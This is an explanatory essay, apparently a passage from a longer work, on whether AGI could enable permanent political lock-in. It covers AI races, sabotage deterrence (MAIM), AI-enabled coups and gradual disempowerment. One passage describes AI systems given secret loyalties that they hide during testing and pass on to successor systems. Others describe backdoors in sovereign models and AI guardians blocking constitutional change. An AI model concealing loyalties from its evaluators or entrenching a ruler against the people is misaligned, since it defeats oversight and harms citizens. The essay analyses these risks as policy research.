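Franco wanted what researchers call lock-in, in which values or institutions become so stable that later generations cannot change them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make lock-in possible, perhaps for millions of years.

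A regime first needs a lasting record of what it wants. Computers can keep the record from decaying by copying the data and correcting any errors. The record could also include an AI that understood the founders' aims in detail, which the regime could consult about cases they had never imagined. American judges, by contrast, still argue about what the framers of the Constitution meant, because nobody can ask them.

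The regime then needs officials and soldiers who will carry out those aims. AI systems can fill these roles. They don't grow old, and if one starts to change its views, the others can replace it with a copy of the original. Finally, the regime has to survive attacks and disasters. It can keep copies of itself in many places, and if its military power is overwhelming, no foreign army can remove it.

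A regime like this would not face most of what has ended dictatorships. Its founder's death would matter much less than Franco's did. It would also have no soldiers or police who might hold their fire, as East Germany's did in Leipzig in 1989.

Rulers have also needed their subjects' money. Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years, until he had to call one in 1640 to pay for a war with the Scots. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that elites have depended on other people's work throughout history, and that capable AI and robots could end this dependence. Elites would then have less reason to pay for schools or put up with democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

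The argument for lock-in depends mainly on two premises. The first is that engineers can build AI that keeps the goals they gave it. They can't do this reliably today, and if they never learn how, a regime that hands its army to AI may lock in the machines' goals instead of its own. The second is that no outside power is strong enough to interfere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They don't argue that one country could reach this position by winning an AI race.

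They also claim only that lock-in would be feasible, and leave open whether anyone would choose it. Some people might choose it for good reasons. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and few Germans consider this tyranny. But Germans could still replace the whole constitution, whereas AI guardians might prevent such a replacement.

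### Can one country get far enough ahead?

Chinese companies have followed American ones closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, which is close to Gref's estimate of six months. A few months earlier, using a somewhat different method, Epoch had estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. These estimates are rough, because a model can do well on tests and still be less useful in practice.

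Leads among American AI companies have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year after its release in March 2023. Within four weeks in late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that took first place on important tests. But the lead stayed in the United States, and a government that controlled all three companies would hardly care which was ahead.

AI methods spread because engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and developers can train a model on a better one's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, about four months after OpenAI introduced its first such model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that R1 needed much less infrastructure than American models, and that senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

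However, the importance of a lag of a few months depends on how much progress the leader makes in that time. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when it automates AI research, and this makes its progress five times faster. The follower needs seven months to reach the same point. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 35 months at the old speed, which is roughly the gap between the first ChatGPT and the best models of autumn 2025. The follower's AI is now far worse than the leader's, even though the follower is still only seven months behind.

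The leader might also keep its best model secret. Rivals then couldn't train on the model's answers or copy published methods, so the short lags of recent years would be a poor guide to how long they would take to catch up.

It is very uncertain whether automated research could make progress five times faster. New ideas have to be tested on chips, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers. A seven-month lead at today's speed is far too short to dominate a nuclear power, so the case for a decisive lead depends on both a large speedup and the leader turning its discoveries into weapons before its rivals catch up or steal the methods.

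Even a large lead may not last. Britain industrialised first, yet by 1914 Germany and the United States both made far more steel. A July 2026 paper from RAND argues that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they are even modestly better at managing its risks and recovering from disruption. A country with a decisive advantage in AI might be able to prevent this by closing every rival's data centres, which Britain could not do to Germany's steelworks. But it would have to act early, against governments that could anticipate it.

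### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Those governments might attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that an attempt to build superintelligence threatens every other state whether it succeeds or fails, because whoever builds it might dominate them or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore threaten to disable the project. They could begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, physically damage the data centre. If each power knows that the others can do this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

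Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state attacks to prevent a rival from gaining dominance through AI, so it needs to know how close the rival is.

AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China could know how advanced the other's AI project is. Satellites and spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information that made its own project look less advanced. Spies sent to monitor a project could also steal its methods and speed up their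 own country's work.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is close to a monopoly, and that intelligence services would detect this 90 per cent of the time. Suppose they also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when no rival is close. There would then be a real alarm in 1.8 per cent of years and a false one in 4.9 per cent, so nearly three alarms in four would be false. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever the danger is rare and the intelligence imperfect. A president who acted on an alarm might start a war over an ordinary commercial project, but waiting for better information might allow a rival to secure the monopoly.

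Other critics question whether the threats would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that a victim may not be able to tell who sabotaged it, and that nobody knows how effective the sabotage would be. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, which drafted the treaty against superintelligence, accepts the basic picture of states under threat. But it finds the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that rivals would believe the threats. An American president might well hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to stop a training run.

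*Against racing to AGI* is more favourable to mutual deterrence, since it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. The paper still expects deterrence to delay AI rather than stop it for good. It also warns that if companies protected their projects well against hackers, missiles might be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They are probably right that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Wildeford had complained that it was unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. The reply supports the prediction much better, because states may be tempted to sabotage each other without reaching a stable balance.

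The measures meant to stabilise MAIM could have mixed effects too. One is to build data centres far from cities, which would reduce civilian deaths in an attack but also make an attack easier to justify.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two researchers at RAND, think the belief in a permanent winner is part of the danger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* draws on what steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want to make AI infrastructure similarly resilient. A government that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack the rival's laboratories. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience to threats of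 preventive war, and combines it with mutual restraint and assurances.

Russia cannot build a frontier model, but its hackers might disable one, so sabotage would give it a more important role than its AI industry does. Dugin could therefore be right that a determined state can prevent a single winner, though for reasons that have little to do with his philosophy, since the hackers would need access to the data centre but not a Russian model or Russian intellect.

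### Fukuyama on what could restart history

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argued that history cannot end in a final political order while science continues. He had thought liberal democracy was final because it satisfied human nature, so if biotechnology changed human nature, a different system might suit the changed people. He also based human rights on what he called Factor X, the bundle of traits that sets human beings apart and gives them equal dignity. If rich parents could buy better genes for their children, their descendants might stop seeing other people as equals and demand different rights for themselves.

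When the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him about AI in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Fukuyama said that any technology can change politics, even if it doesn't change human nature. Large factories concentrated power and strengthened central governments. People expected the internet to spread power out, and he thinks it did so too well, because citizens no longer agree on basic facts. He expects political systems to keep changing as long as technology keeps developing.

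He was much less willing to predict the effects of AGI. He compared the question to asking Thomas Edison what people would do with electricity over the next hundred years, and he wouldn't say whether AI would help or harm the cause of democracy in China. But he doubted that American models would undermine the Communist Party through hidden biases, since Chinese developers can train their own models on Chinese texts. He thought the big question was whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected they would.

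Fukuyama also doubted that a superintelligence could design a better system than liberal democracy. He said that political judgement depends on local knowledge, and that what works in China may fail in India or work in only some parts of it. Good institutions come from trial and error, which lock-in would end.

Two of his other remarks make lock-in easier to imagine. He opposes extending human life because societies change when one generation replaces another, and he mentioned Franco and Fidel Castro as rulers who had already lasted too long. He also said that governments had failed to make people compliant through labour camps and propaganda because human nature was too resistant, but that genetic engineering or drugs might succeed.

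His rule that technology keeps history moving has an exception, since a winner might be able to stop technological progress. In the 1630s Japan's shoguns cut off most contact with Europe. They also restricted the making of guns. Their political system lasted more than two centuries and fell only after American steamships arrived in 1853. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, and could allow only the inventions that kept it in power.

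### A coup inside the winning country

Whether the United States or China wins, particular people in that country would control the decisive AI, and they might not be the people who control its government today. People who ask which country will win tend to overlook this because they treat each country as if it were one person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

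On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a president whose soldiers and officials are AI systems loyal to him alone. Soldiers like that could have cleared the building before the vote.

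They describe two other dangers. Someone who helps to build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide in tests and pass on to the systems it helped to design. Years later the AI might be running much of the army. Or a few people in a company or government might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. They would need few human allies, so fewer people could betray the plot.

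Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems should refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and that no small group should have sole use of the most powerful systems. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also recommends audits to find secret loyalties and laws against surveillance, though it says there has been little empirical work on this danger. It lists successful alignment to bad values as a possible route to totalitarian rule. Solving the technical problem of control would therefore not be enough, because an AI could perfectly obey a would-be dictator.

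The danger exists in every political system, although a democracy with working courts starts with more safeguards against it. Autocrats have reason to worry too. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries left Ukraine and drove most of the way to Moscow before he called them off. Putin might reasonably prefer machines that cannot mutiny, but he would then have to trust whoever programmed them.

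Sovereign AI can make this problem worse. A domestic model protects a country against foreign backdoors, but someone at home can still plant one. If Russia's ministries and army all relied on the same two approved models, one engineer who secretly put a backdoor in one of them could compromise half the state.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers can strike, soldiers can desert, and governments need taxpayers. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, partly because so many men without a vote had fought in the First World War. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose this influence, even if every AI followed its instructions well.

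Each step in handing work over to AI might look sensible. A ministry that uses AI to judge benefit claims saves money, a company that replaces its managers with AI beats one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human decisions loses. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and the state comes to depend on their taxes instead of the public's. The country still has its flag, its parliament and its seat in the United Nations, and no foreign power tells it what to do, but its citizens have less and less effect on what it does.

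Carvalho thinks AI companies might become powerful enough to punish a country by withdrawing their services, as if its whole workforce had gone on strike. A government facing this threat would have formal sovereignty but little freedom to use it. His closest historical comparison is with indigenous societies under colonialism, which Dugin also uses. But in Carvalho's version a small elite and its AI companies would hold the power, and they could treat their own countrymen this way.

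Oil states are a partial test of what happens when governments need their citizens less, because oil money funds the government, and many of them are autocracies. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, mainly because it already had strong institutions and a habit of using them. Voters could in principle use their institutions in the same way with AI, by taxing it or owning shares in it while they still have influence. But the comparison is too reassuring in one respect, because Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and defend the country, and with sufficiently capable AI it might not.

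Fukuyama doesn't expect to reach that point. He told Walker that human desires have no limit, so people will always find more things to do, and that they want work because it gives them dignity. Walker answered that people might still have projects but earn no income from them if AI could do everything more cheaply. The disagreement matters because people with unpaid projects have no wages to withhold.

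Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a process that competition between states makes harder to stop. If France keeps human judges and generals while its rivals switch to faster machines, it may fear falling behind. Here many independent powers would help cause the outcome, and a binding agreement between them might be the only way to avoid it.

### One permanent regime or several?

Suppose the world has five blocs of equal size, and each has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance that all five become permanent dictatorships is about 0.2 per cent. If one government ruled everyone and ran the same risk, the chance of a worldwide permanent dictatorship would be 30 per cent. This is a very strong reason to want several powers.

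But on average, 30 per cent of humanity would live under a permanent dictatorship in either case. With five blocs, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one becomes such a dictatorship. These figures quantify Amodei's objection that a balance of power does not protect people from their own governments.

The blocs might also cooperate to keep their rulers in power. After 1815 the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia worked together against revolutions, and in 1849 Russian troops helped Austria crush a rising in Hungary. Five years later Austria sided with Russia's enemies in the Crimean War, and the two powers' rivalry eventually broke up the arrangement. Governments with AI might make a more durable arrangement if each could check that the others were keeping to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's condition for lock-in is that most of the world's powers agree to it, and a group of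 frightened rulers could meet that condition without any of them winning.

The rulers might need to agree only that no state will interfere in another's internal affairs, which Russia and China already ask for. Each would use AI to deal with opponents at home and promise not to help the other rulers' opponents. North Korea shows how long a regime can last without AI. It borders a rich democracy, yet the same family has ruled it since 1948, through a severe famine and the deaths of two leaders. South Korea's example does little to help North Koreans if they can't leave. Still, their government is vulnerable to outside pressure because it depends heavily on trade with China.

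Rivalry has brought down closed regimes in the past by forcing them to modernise. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open discussion in the Soviet Union partly because its economy was falling behind, and he lost control of the result. He needed scientists and managers to tell him the truth, and they were unlikely to do that if they were afraid to speak. If AI could do the research and report honestly to the ruler alone, a regime could keep up with its rivals without giving its educated citizens any freedom. Several such regimes could then compete with each other indefinitely without any of them falling.

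An essay in Hype&Hyper imagines a victor ending history through AI, and presents family, community, nation and faith as sources of resistance. These may well be worth defending for other reasons, but the authorities in that world could predict a devout family's behavior as easily as anyone else's. Such a family would need limits on what its own government may do with AI, and someone powerful enough to enforce them.
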